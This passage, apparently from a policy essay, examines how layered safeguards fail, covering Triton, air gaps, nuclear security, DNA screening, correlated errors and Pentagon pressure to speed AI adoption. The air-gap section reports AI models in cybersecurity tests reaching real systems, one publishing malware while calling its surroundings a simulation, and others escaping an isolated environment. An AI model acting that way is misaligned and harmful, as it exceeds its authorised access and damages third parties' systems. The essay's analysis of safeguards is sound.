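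|---|---|---|
| Dangerous upset | Once in 10 years | Whenever the attacker chooses |
| Operator misses it | 1 in 10 | Certain |
| Shutdown system fails | 1 in 100 | Certain |
| Relief valve fails | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Disaster | Once in a million years | 1 in 100 per attempt |

Only the valve is left, because it has no software. If the attacker did the same at 100 similar plants, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63 per cent. The valve's chance of failing may be higher than 1 in 100, since engineers choose its size for the upsets they expect.

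The original figure of one in a million years was correct for random failures. A worn valve, a distracted operator and a broken shutdown system are unlikely to coincide by chance, but an attacker can arrange for all three to happen together. Engineers cannot simply add a failure rate for attacks. They can estimate how often a valve sticks from thousands of valves, but past attacks are a less reliable guide to future ones because attackers learn from earlier attempts and their tools improve.

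Based on this calculation, one possible remedy is to keep at least one or two layers of protection that no software can reach. With a second mechanical device of a different kind, also failing 1 time in 100, the chance of both failing would be 1 in 10,000 per attempt.

### Triton, 2017

In 2017, attackers got into the safety shutdown system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) gives the US government's account. The attackers moved from the plant's office network to its industrial network and then to the safety system. Their malware, Triton, targeted one model of Triconex safety controller, made by the French company Schneider Electric. It gave them complete remote control of the safety system, so they could have stopped it from acting in an emergency.

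The attackers were discovered because their software, Triton, had bugs. In August 2017 the bugs caused an anomaly that several of the safety controllers detected, and the plant shut down automatically. Investigators looking into the shutdown found Triton. The attackers later broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded.

Julian Gutmanis, a consultant who helped the plant recover, told an interviewer, "We knew that we couldn't rely on the integrity of the safety systems", according to a summary by WaterISAC, a security group for the American water industry. That loss of trust is itself a serious harm, because a plant whose shutdown system may be compromised can't safely keep running, and its owner may not be able to tell from the controllers themselves whether they are sound.

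The United States blamed a Russian government research institute and in 2022 published criminal charges against one of its employees. *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors*, a joint advisory by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the Department of Energy, describes him as a co-conspirator in the use of Triton.

Schneider Electric corrected the weakness in a new version of the controller in June 2018, but the FBI found in 2022 that older versions were still in use. The FBI advised plants to put safety systems on isolated networks, lock the controllers in cabinets, and display an alarm whenever a controller's physical key is in the position that allows reprogramming. The key is a good interlock because a remote attacker can't turn it, but it works only if somebody turns it back after maintenance.

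The safeguards partly worked against Triton, and nobody was hurt. The controllers checked themselves and put the plant into a safe state when they detected a problem. But they caught the attack because the attackers had made programming errors, and an attacker with a capable AI coding tool might make fewer. Triton also worked only on certain versions of one controller, which limited how many plants it could threaten. The FBI judged that a similar attack could be designed for other makes. If AI makes it easier to adapt attacks to different controllers, the differences between plants will protect them less than they did in 2017.

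### Separation from the internet

An *air gap*, or isolation from the internet, is a sound precaution for a dangerous facility, and many people assume that it makes the facility safe from hackers. The FBI recommends air gaps for safety systems, along with one-way gateways, which let a plant's managers receive data from the safety system but not send anything back.

Isolation is hard to maintain because managers want live production figures, suppliers want to service their equipment remotely, and engineers have to bring in software updates. The Stuxnet worm, which investigators discovered in 2010, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, although the plant's control network was not connected to the internet. The worm spread partly on removable drives, and it showed operators normal readings while it damaged the centrifuges.

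An organisation can also be wrong about whether a system is isolated. In September 2026 Anthropic reported on four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that was installed on 15 real systems. It repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite strong evidence that they were real. Another model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode.

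Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. The company found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 test records, but missed one from January that it identified only in August. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as bad. Somebody may hear a relief valve leak, but a broken air gap is harder to notice because an open network connection can look exactly like a closed one until something uses it.

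Working isolation can also fail. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

These incidents show that claims of isolation need regular testing, as shutdown valves do. They don't show that an AI system could reach a controller with no cable or radio link to the outside, because the test environments were isolated by software settings. The models were also supposed to be attacking something, and they ran without the filters that Anthropic puts on its public products. Anthropic describes secure infrastructure as one of several layers of protection and wants the models to behave well when the other layers fail.

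### Physical barriers at nuclear sites

The case for existing safeguards is strongest for civilian nuclear facilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, held workshops in 2025 with nuclear security experts on whether AI could help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a facility. The forum's *Research Update* (2026) concludes that physical barriers and well-established security substantially reduce both risks, and that biology and cybersecurity lack this advantage.

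The argument is convincing for theft of nuclear material. A would-be bomb maker's main obstacle is getting several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are kept in guarded stores, and a chatbot's advice cannot supply either. Guards, fences, cameras and locked vaults work the same way whether or not a thief has an AI system.

Sabotage is less clear-cut because it may not require removing anything from the site. The experts worried that AI could piece together scattered public information about a site, help plan an attack, or produce messages that deceive staff. Nuclear operators have long published a great deal to reassure the public, which was less risky when an attacker had to request documents and read them one by one. The Forum expects AI to speed up familiar threats rather than create new ones.

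The Forum calls its findings preliminary, and they do not cover AI that nuclear facilities use in their own operations. Developers also could not see the classified details that would show how well particular sites are protected. The Forum suggests that strengthening the security of facilities may be better than concentrating on what AI models can do. This suggestion is convenient for its members, who build the models, but it follows from the physical argument, and the nuclear experts at the workshops had no obvious reason to favour AI companies.

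### From knowledge to a pathogen

The microbes and equipment that could be used to start an epidemic can't all be kept under guard, because dangerous microbes exist in nature and thousands of laboratories use the equipment for medicine and research. An attacker would still need a design, materials, practical skill and a way to spread the result. These requirements make an attack harder, but none of them works like a lock that only an authorised person can open.

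AI is most obviously lowering the first obstacle. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a study, published in *Science* in August 2026, in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses. The viruses infect only bacteria and may lead to new treatments. Somebody would still have to make a pathogen from a harmful design, even if it were as lethal as the combination of pathogens in RAND's scenario.

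The best public test of whether AI helps beginners with that step is a trial the research company Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). In the trial, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory with a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Participants were randomly split into two groups: 77 had access to leading AI models and the internet, and 76 had the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions about biology.

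Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Over the weeks, the AI users lost some confidence in the models, while the people without AI grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

The trial does not rule out that AI made a difference. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting it. The AI users tended to do better on individual tasks. For example, 69 per cent of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they got further through most of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues estimate that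 AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from somewhat harmful (0.74 times) to quite helpful (2.6 times).

Knowing why AI didn't help more is important for predicting what later models will do. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, the practical feel for a procedure that people learn by watching and doing. If so, better chatbots may not help beginners much. But Homeland Security Newswire reports that researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND reread the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Better models can fix that, and developers have released several generations since the trial.

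Automation could also reduce the need for skilled laboratory workers. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected an AI model to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making a protein by about 40 per cent. People still had to keep the laboratory running.

The trial is therefore reassuring about beginners using mid-2025 models, but much less so about trained biologists or late-2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. The organisers also supplied the materials, so the trial left out the difficulty a real attacker would face in obtaining them.

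### Screening DNA orders

Biologists often order custom DNA from companies that make it. Before sending an order, a careful supplier compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer is a legitimate user. This screening is the closest thing in biology to an interlock. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the American think tank IFP, calls synthetic DNA the best place to interrupt the path to an engineered pandemic, because nearly every route to such a pathogen requires it and relatively few companies can make complex genes.

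Screening has been patchy for most of its history. The first US guidance, issued in 2010, was voluntary. The Biden administration made screening a condition of federal research funding, but an executive order in mid-2025 overturned that requirement, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In October 2023, when screening was still voluntary, MIT researchers tested suppliers and found that nearly all failed to stop orders they should have rejected, according to the website of UNMC, a medical university in Nebraska.

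On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, and report flagged orders. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy also requires new benchtop machines to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This requirement is a much better interlock than a rule about who may buy the machine, because it applies each time someone uses the machine.

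The policy's biggest gap is that it does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points this out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* A supplier that sells only to these customers has little reason to pay for screening, and can undercut competitors that do. NTI adds that a later administration can revise the policy and that NIST's work depends on funding.

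*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of reporting in *Science*, quotes biosecurity experts who mostly welcomed the change but listed further limits. The policy applies only in the United States. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange older benchtop machines. People can also modify a microbe without ordering its DNA from scratch.

Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, discusses these efforts and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to American customers. That seems plausible for large exporters, but less so for small companies that sell only in their own countries.

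Screening can be useful without being universal. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that also helped fund the novice trial. The goals are for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90 per cent of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent screened and nine in ten of those did it well, about 72 per cent of suppliers would catch a dangerous order.

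As with the chemical plant, that figure applies to a buyer who picks a supplier at random. A buyer who knew which companies did not screen would order from them. The goals therefore also include keeping buyers unsure which suppliers would let an order through, so that a wrong guess risks a report to the FBI. This protection is real, but unlike a relief valve, which works just as well when everyone knows about it, it is fragile because it depends partly on secrecy.

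A study published in *Science* in October 2025 found that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could get past screening software in computer tests, according to the Hindustan Times article. The study did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous, and the screening companies distributed fixes before the study appeared. Suppliers will need to keep installing such fixes as long as design tools improve.

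Congress could close the main American gap. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a bill, introduced in January 2026, that would have the commerce secretary require gene suppliers to screen their orders and customers, regardless of who funds the work. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced a June open letter in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of DNA manufacturers called for mandatory screening. A similar bill is before the House. Both bills will expire in early January 2027 if Congress does not pass them, and NTI hopes the next Congress will quickly enact a combined version.

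Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, considers screening necessary but only one measure among many. She would put more money into vaccines and preparing hospitals, which would save lives in any pandemic, including one that began in nature or in an unscreened laboratory.

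## How safeguards fail together or are weakened

Layers of protection can fail together by accident, as well as when an attacker disables several at once. In the earlier example of missile warning, two alarms meant a 99 per cent chance of a real attack, provided the sensors erred independently. Suppose instead that half of one sensor's false alarms coincide with a false alarm from the other. Over the same ten million days, officers would see about 5,000 false double alarms instead of 10, alongside the 980 real attacks that both sensors detect. Two alarms would then mean only about a 16 per cent chance of attack (980 out of 5,980).

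A much weaker connection still does damage:

| How often the second sensor repeats a false alarm | False double alarms | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,000 (independent) | 10 | 99% |
| 1 time in 100 | 100 | 91% |
| 1 time in 10 | 1,000 | 49% |
| 1 time in 2 | 5,000 | 16% |
| Every time | 9,999 | 9% |

In the last row, the second sensor adds no information, so the chance is the same as after a single alarm. The officers on duty would see the same two alarms in every row, so somebody has to find the connection between the sensors beforehand.

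Engineers who assess nuclear reactors routinely allow for common-cause failure by estimating what share of a part's failures would also disable its duplicates. They often use figures between 1 and 10 per cent. For the reactor with four protection channels described earlier, the chance of a blocked shutdown was about 1 in 250,000 if the channels failed independently. If 5 per cent of failures disabled all four channels, it would be about 1 in 2,000. A fifth identical channel would hardly help, because the shared fault would disable it too, but a channel of a different design might help.

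### How AI could connect separate checks

Suppose a government used one AI model to interpret both satellite and radar data, summarise intelligence and draft options for the president. The sensors would still work on different principles, but if the model had learned to treat an unusual cluster of space launches as an attack, it could make that mistake with both sets of data.

Missile-warning models from different companies may make the same errors if they were trained on the same simulated attacks. Developers have to use simulations because no country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack.

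Systems that share a supplier can also fail together. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including ones at airlines, hospitals and banks that had little else in common.

One error can also look like two independent pieces of evidence. Suppose AI software misreads a satellite signal as a launch, and an AI-written intelligence summary mentions the launch. An adviser asks a chatbot whether anything supports the satellite warning, and the chatbot cites the summary. The adviser now believes two sources support the warning, although both are based on the same misreading.

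Using several different programs helps less than one might expect. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of 27 programs written separately to the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The programs were almost always right, but two or more failed together on 1,255 of a million test cases, far more often than if their errors had been independent, because different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult cases.

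Language models can also fail together. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The 60 per cent figure comes from exam questions, so it can't be used in the warning example, which concerns missile data. But the result is a good reason to measure whether two models fail together instead of assuming that they don't.

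People can also stop acting as independent safeguards when an adversary targets them together. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*. They point out that screening of nuclear personnel assumes that a person's weaknesses do not depend on what an adversary does. With AI and commercially available personal data, an adversary could send tailored messages to many people with nuclear duties at once, and only the recipients might know. The estimate of a one-in-a-trillion chance that four launch officers would all be willing to fire without an order assumed that nobody was trying to influence all four. The warning comes from interviews rather than a known attack, and persuading officers to launch would be far harder than distracting or demoralising them.

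### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. He developed the idea after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which involved several problems that would not have been disastrous alone. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought that the valve was shut and that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling.

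Perrow attributed such accidents to a combination of two properties. *Interactive complexity* means that parts of a system can affect one another in ways its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot easily see. *Tight coupling* means that one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack to stop and think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely brings down another. Perrow expected small faults in a system with both properties to combine sooner or later in a way nobody had planned for. By "normal" he meant that such accidents are built into the system, not that they are frequent. He thought that nuclear power and nuclear weapons had both properties and that people should abandon them.

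Perrow also argued that operators of a complex system need freedom to improvise when something unexpected happens, but that a tightly coupled system needs strict central control because there is no time to improvise. He thought an organisation could not provide both.

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to manage it. On American aircraft carriers, officers normally run operations through a strict hierarchy, but even a low-ranking sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing. Air traffic controllers and the staff of a well-run nuclear plant had similar habits. These *high-reliability organisations* put safety first, train constantly, keep backups and study small errors before they become large ones. The researchers claimed only that good management can make accidents much rarer than Perrow's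 theory suggests, not that it can eliminate them.

This reply works best for tasks that people repeat often. An aircraft carrier's crew handles many landings a day and finds out within seconds whether each one went well. Missile-warning officers have never seen a real nuclear attack, and nuclear launch crews have never fired in war, so both groups have to prepare through exercises.

AI could move nuclear command further into Perrow's dangerous group, since large models are hard to inspect and armed forces want them mainly for speed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February meeting of more than 60 specialists in AI and nuclear policy. One panellist argued that slow responses to a crisis can be useful because they give diplomats and officials time to talk and hold back. This delay is a form of what Perrow calls slack.

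### Sagan's nuclear history and the trouble with backups

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the records of American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found a long series of close calls, many previously unknown to the public. These forces should have been a favourable case for the optimists' theory, because they had plenty of money, strict discipline and an overwhelming reason to avoid mistakes.

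Several safeguard failures happened during the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring error made the alarm sound the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots had been told there would be no practice alerts, so they believed war had started. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

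Three days later, operators at a radar station in New Jersey reported that a missile had been launched from Cuba and was expected to hit near Tampa, Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. Seventeen years later, in the 1979 false alarm, a simulated attack was again reported to officers as real. An organisation that learned reliably from its small errors should have prevented the second mistake.

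Sagan also argued that adding backups can make a system less safe. In the 1960s, Strategic Air Command kept a bomber flying over the missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the base went silent, the crew could report whether it had been attacked or had only lost communications. A B-52 on this duty crashed near Thule in January 1968. If it had hit the base and one of its nuclear bombs had detonated, commanders would have seen signs of a nuclear explosion and lost contact with both the radar and the aircraft meant to explain the radar's silence. The bombs' safety design made this very unlikely, but the risk existed only because of the backup flights.

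In a 2004 paper on guarding nuclear sites, Sagan described how backups that rely on people can fail. Extra guards help against outsiders, but any of them might help steal nuclear material. If one guard in 1,000 would do so, the chance of having at least one such guard is about 1 per cent in a force of 10 and nearly 10 per cent in a force of 100. People also check less carefully when they expect someone else to check. In August 2007 airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several crews should have inspected the missiles, but nobody noticed the warheads for about 36 hours.

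Finally, people may take more risks when a new safeguard makes a system safer. For example, a government that trusts its AI-assisted warning system might keep more missiles ready for instant launch.

Backups are not usually a mistake, but their effect depends largely on whether the system needs all of its parts to agree before it acts, or only one. A second launch key makes an unauthorised launch harder because a crew needs both keys. A second route for sending launch orders makes retaliation more certain, but it also gives a false order another way through. Similarly, an AI tool that can only flag a warning as doubtful adds protection against a mistaken launch, but one that can raise an alarm by itself adds another source of false alarms.

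### Eighty years without an accidental detonation

No nuclear weapon has ever produced a nuclear yield by accident, and no government has launched one by mistake. People who trust the safeguards often cite this record, and it rules out the most pessimistic estimates. If the chance of such an event had been 10 per cent a year, the chance of going 80 years without one would have been about 1 in 4,600.

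The record is weak evidence about smaller risks. A risk of 1 per cent a year would leave about a 45 per cent chance of 80 clean years, yet it would make an accident more likely than not within the next 70 years. The record therefore cannot show whether a system has been safe or lucky, just as 32 accidents without a detonation could not confirm that a warhead meets its one-in-a-million limit.

The close calls contain more information than the count of zero alone, although Sagan and his critics read them differently. A critic can say that the safeguards worked each time. It helps to ask whether a safeguard designed for the purpose stopped the accident, and how much protection was left. In 1979, a designed safeguard, the comparison with sensor data, exposed the false alarm. At Volk Field, an officer in a car had to improvise to stop the aircraft on the runway.

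The safety record also reflects equipment and practices that have since changed. The Air Force stopped flying armed bombers on alert in 1968 and replaced older warheads, so the risk of an accident is probably lower now than its average since 1945. AI could lower that risk further or raise it, and a good record from before AI can't show which.

### Pressure for speed in 2026

People can also weaken a safeguard by switching it off or no longer funding it. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators disabled the emergency cooling system and bypassed some automatic shutdown signals to finish a test.

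The United States has recently given its armed forces strong reasons to shorten checks on AI. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to become an "AI-first" force in a strategy from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He argued that slowness is a greater danger than imperfectly aligned AI, and he set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not written into law. As worded, that power could extend to department policies such as Directive 3000.09, the rule on autonomous weapons, although the strategy does not mention it. Hegseth also called for eliminating "blockers" in a sentence that covers data sharing, testing, certification and hiring. This could mean removing obstacles to testing, but the sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding",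 which suggests that he counted testing among the obstacles.

The same memo requires suppliers to make their newest models available to the military within 30 days of public release. Newer models often make fewer mistakes, and an army with outdated software may lose. But if the whole department moves to the same model within a month, a flaw will reach many offices before anyone has much experience with the model. The memo partly offsets this risk by also requiring program managers to build AI systems from replaceable parts so that they can swap models quickly, which could help them remove a faulty one.

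The published text is evidence of general pressure on testing rather than of weaker nuclear safeguards. It does not mention nuclear weapons or remove any lock or launch procedure.

In the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) October survey of ten Pentagon AI projects, some officials were unsure about monitoring or said that their requirements did not follow the department's principles for responsible AI. Six teams had also identified risks in using their system in the field, KJZZ reported. Careful teams should identify such risks, so this is not a bad sign by itself, and most teams had taken at least first steps to apply the principles. The auditors selected the ten projects, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, so the proportions may not hold for the Pentagon's other AI work.

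More worryingly, the office that oversees this work has few people left to help projects follow the principles, although these remain in place. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that only three of the office's ten posts were filled in February, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April. The council where different parts of the department discuss problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four of those parts said they ran into difficulties during the gap that more collaboration could have eased. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing, but had done neither by 22 October. Officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation.

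### Faster reviews and a new command

Hegseth's memo of 28 September on counter-drone weapons changes the incentives of the people who review them. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, reports that reviewers must treat delay as an operational risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* gives the details:

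- legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need;
- a military service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk;
- reviewers will grant interim approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk;
- anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force.

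*Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the corrected guidance of 5 November tells officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The summaries mention no matching requirement to record the risk of approving something too soon. A reviewer with doubts therefore has an incentive to approve.

There is a good case for much of this. Counter-drone weapons protect people, and a base without them may be attacked while it waits for reviews to finish. The department stated in a release, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, that the memo does not authorise compromises to the safety of the public or service members. Sagan's work even suggests that repeated reviews may add little if each team assumes that another has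 reviewed carefully.

However, when several services rely on one shared review, a flaw it misses can reach all of them. Suppose that each review misses a serious flaw one time in five. If three services reviewed a weapon independently, all three would miss the flaw less than 1 per cent of the time. With one shared review, there is a 20 per cent chance that the flaw is missed and all three services field the flawed weapon. In practice, separate reviews often use the same test data, so sharing a review probably sacrifices less protection than this example suggests.

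On 30 September Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star officer will lead and which will build and supply drones and other autonomous systems for the whole military. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* notes that the last new command of this kind was Space Command in 2019. The Pentagon plans to choose a commander by 7 January 2027. According to Vincent, it needs Congress to authorise the command, but the project's leaders wrote that the secretary can delegate his existing powers if legislation does not come.

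The command does not itself weaken any safeguard, and one responsible officer may be easier to hold to account than several scattered programmes. But it could put the same software in far more weapons, so a single flaw could make 10,000 drones fail together, rather than 100 separately. Much will depend on how many of the command's staff work on preventing harm. Gallego asked in June whether the Pentagon's existing drone group had anyone dedicated to protecting civilians.

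A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to software functions that are critical to safety or security. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that programmers must treat AI-written code as "unverified input" and put it through the same tests as code written by hand, and that they remain responsible for it.

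The instruction also requires teams to record which AI models, versions and important datasets they used to write or test their software. This is the most useful part for preventing common-cause failure, since engineers who discover that a model tends to introduce a particular flaw can look up every system it helped to build. The human review is less certain to work, because reviewers, like pilots and officers, are tempted to trust a usually reliable machine, and AI can produce code much faster than anyone can read it.

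### Fail-safe reviews

People inside an organisation tend to miss the connections between its safeguards, partly because each team knows only its own safeguards. A *fail-safe review* brings in outsiders to examine a country's nuclear weapons, communications and warning systems together for ways that somebody could use a weapon by accident, by mistake or without permission.

Congress ordered such a review in the defence act for fiscal 2022, and an independent advisory committee carried it out. NTI says it had campaigned for the review since early 2020. The committee finished in 2024, and NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* lists its final report as a source. NTI calls the committee's work the first such review in more than 30 years. The previous one, led by the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick in the early 1990s, helped bring about the external control that the US Navy added to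 its submarine missiles. This suggests that reviews can lead to changes in the safeguards themselves, but only if the government acts on them.

In September 2026 Isabelle Williams of NTI called for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct new fail-safe reviews that cover AI. She argues in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. She adds that most people who build advanced models do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear officials do not understand the models.

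A review held once every 30 years cannot keep up with software that may change every few months. The review would have to examine how the military approves and replaces models, not just the models in use that year. Other nuclear states would also have to be willing to hold their own reviews. NTI has promoted the idea in Beijing, but China keeps even the size of its arsenal secret and is unlikely to publish the weaknesses in its command system.

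### Risk frameworks and a limit on accidental launch

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes standard tests for AI in nuclear command and in the upkeep of warheads. Testers would measure how often a model makes things up under realistic conditions, watch operators use it when tired, distracted or under pressure, and attack the system to see how the software and its users respond. Studying the operators as well as the model is an improvement on ordinary software testing, because people treated machine advice so differently from one experiment to the next.

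Under the proposal, US Strategic Command, nuclear weapons officials and military researchers would write the framework, and Strategic Command would carry it out with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The division that has filled three of its ten posts is part of that office. Hegseth's January memo told the office to speed up the use of AI and to rank projects partly by how fast they move. The office would need more staff, and probably protection from its own deadlines, before it could credibly tell Strategic Command to wait.

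A simpler idea from the Federation of American Scientists meeting would help with persistence. Agencies would set up "firebreaks" that require a new review and new tests before a tool approved for a low-risk job, such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance, could be used for warning or targeting.

*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) proposes a numerical limit instead, such as keeping the annual chance of an accidental nuclear launch below one in ten million. The method comes from civilian reactor safety and resembles the way chemical-plant engineers multiply the failure rates of successive safeguards.

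Suppose that warning software falsely reports an attack once a year. Automatic checks miss 1 in 100 of these errors, officers miss 1 in 100 of those that remain, and the president orders a launch in 1 in 100 of the cases that reach that stage. The risk of a mistaken launch is then one in a million a year, ten times the proposed limit. If the officers instead miss half of the remaining errors, because they see only what the automatic checks have passed on, the risk rises to 1 in 20,000 a year. Analysts using this method must therefore estimate how each safeguard performs after the others have failed, which is the hardest number to find.

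The record of reactor accidents also suggests that such calculations can understate risk. In 1986 American regulators set a goal of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. Reactors worldwide have now operated for a total of roughly 20,000 years, with large releases at Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one per 10,000 years. The comparison is a little unfair, because the goal applied only to American reactors, none of which has had such a release. Even so, the Chernobyl disaster came from a disabled safeguard and the Fukushima disaster from a flood that reached several backups at once, and both causes are easy to leave out of a calculation.

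Nobody could confirm a limit of one in ten million from experience, because that would take about 30 million years without an accidental launch. Saltini and Pan accept that governments may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence. They think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control alone guarantees. That seems right, as long as nobody mistakes the calculated number for a measured one.

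### AI as an aid to safeguards

AI could also strengthen many of these safeguards. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting favoured starting with limited tasks such as maintenance, spotting odd readings, finding security flaws and helping to verify arms control agreements. People usually have time to correct mistakes in these tasks. Shaw and colleagues list greater confidence in missile warnings among the main opportunities, though their interviewees also feared that AI would corrupt the information leaders receive and lead to "good decisions based on bad information".

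The gain could be large if the AI makes different mistakes from the sensors. In the earlier case, two alarms meant only a 16 per cent chance of attack. If an AI tool examined each double alarm, recognised nine in ten of the false ones and wrongly dismissed 1 in 100 of the real ones, the chance that a remaining alarm was real would rise to about 66 per cent. If the tool made the same mistakes as the sensors and recognised only one in ten false alarms, the chance would rise to only 18 per cent.

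Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, would use AI closer to the decision. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) rejects letting AI choose targets or courses of action, but wants models to estimate how an adversary would respond to an attack. In his invented example, a model predicts that if the United States destroyed a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons, the chance of a nuclear strike would be 10 per cent for Guam and 2 per cent for Hawaii. Commanders would treat this as one input among several. He concludes that if models can predict these responses better than people, it would be irresponsible not to use them.

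That condition is very hard to test. Only one war has involved nuclear attacks, so there is almost no data to check a forecast of 2 per cent against. Researchers could compare a model's predictions about smaller events, such as troop movements or retaliatory strikes, with those of experienced analysts. This would rule out models that did badly, but one that did well might still fail in a nuclear crisis, and its exact-looking percentages could give a commander false confidence.

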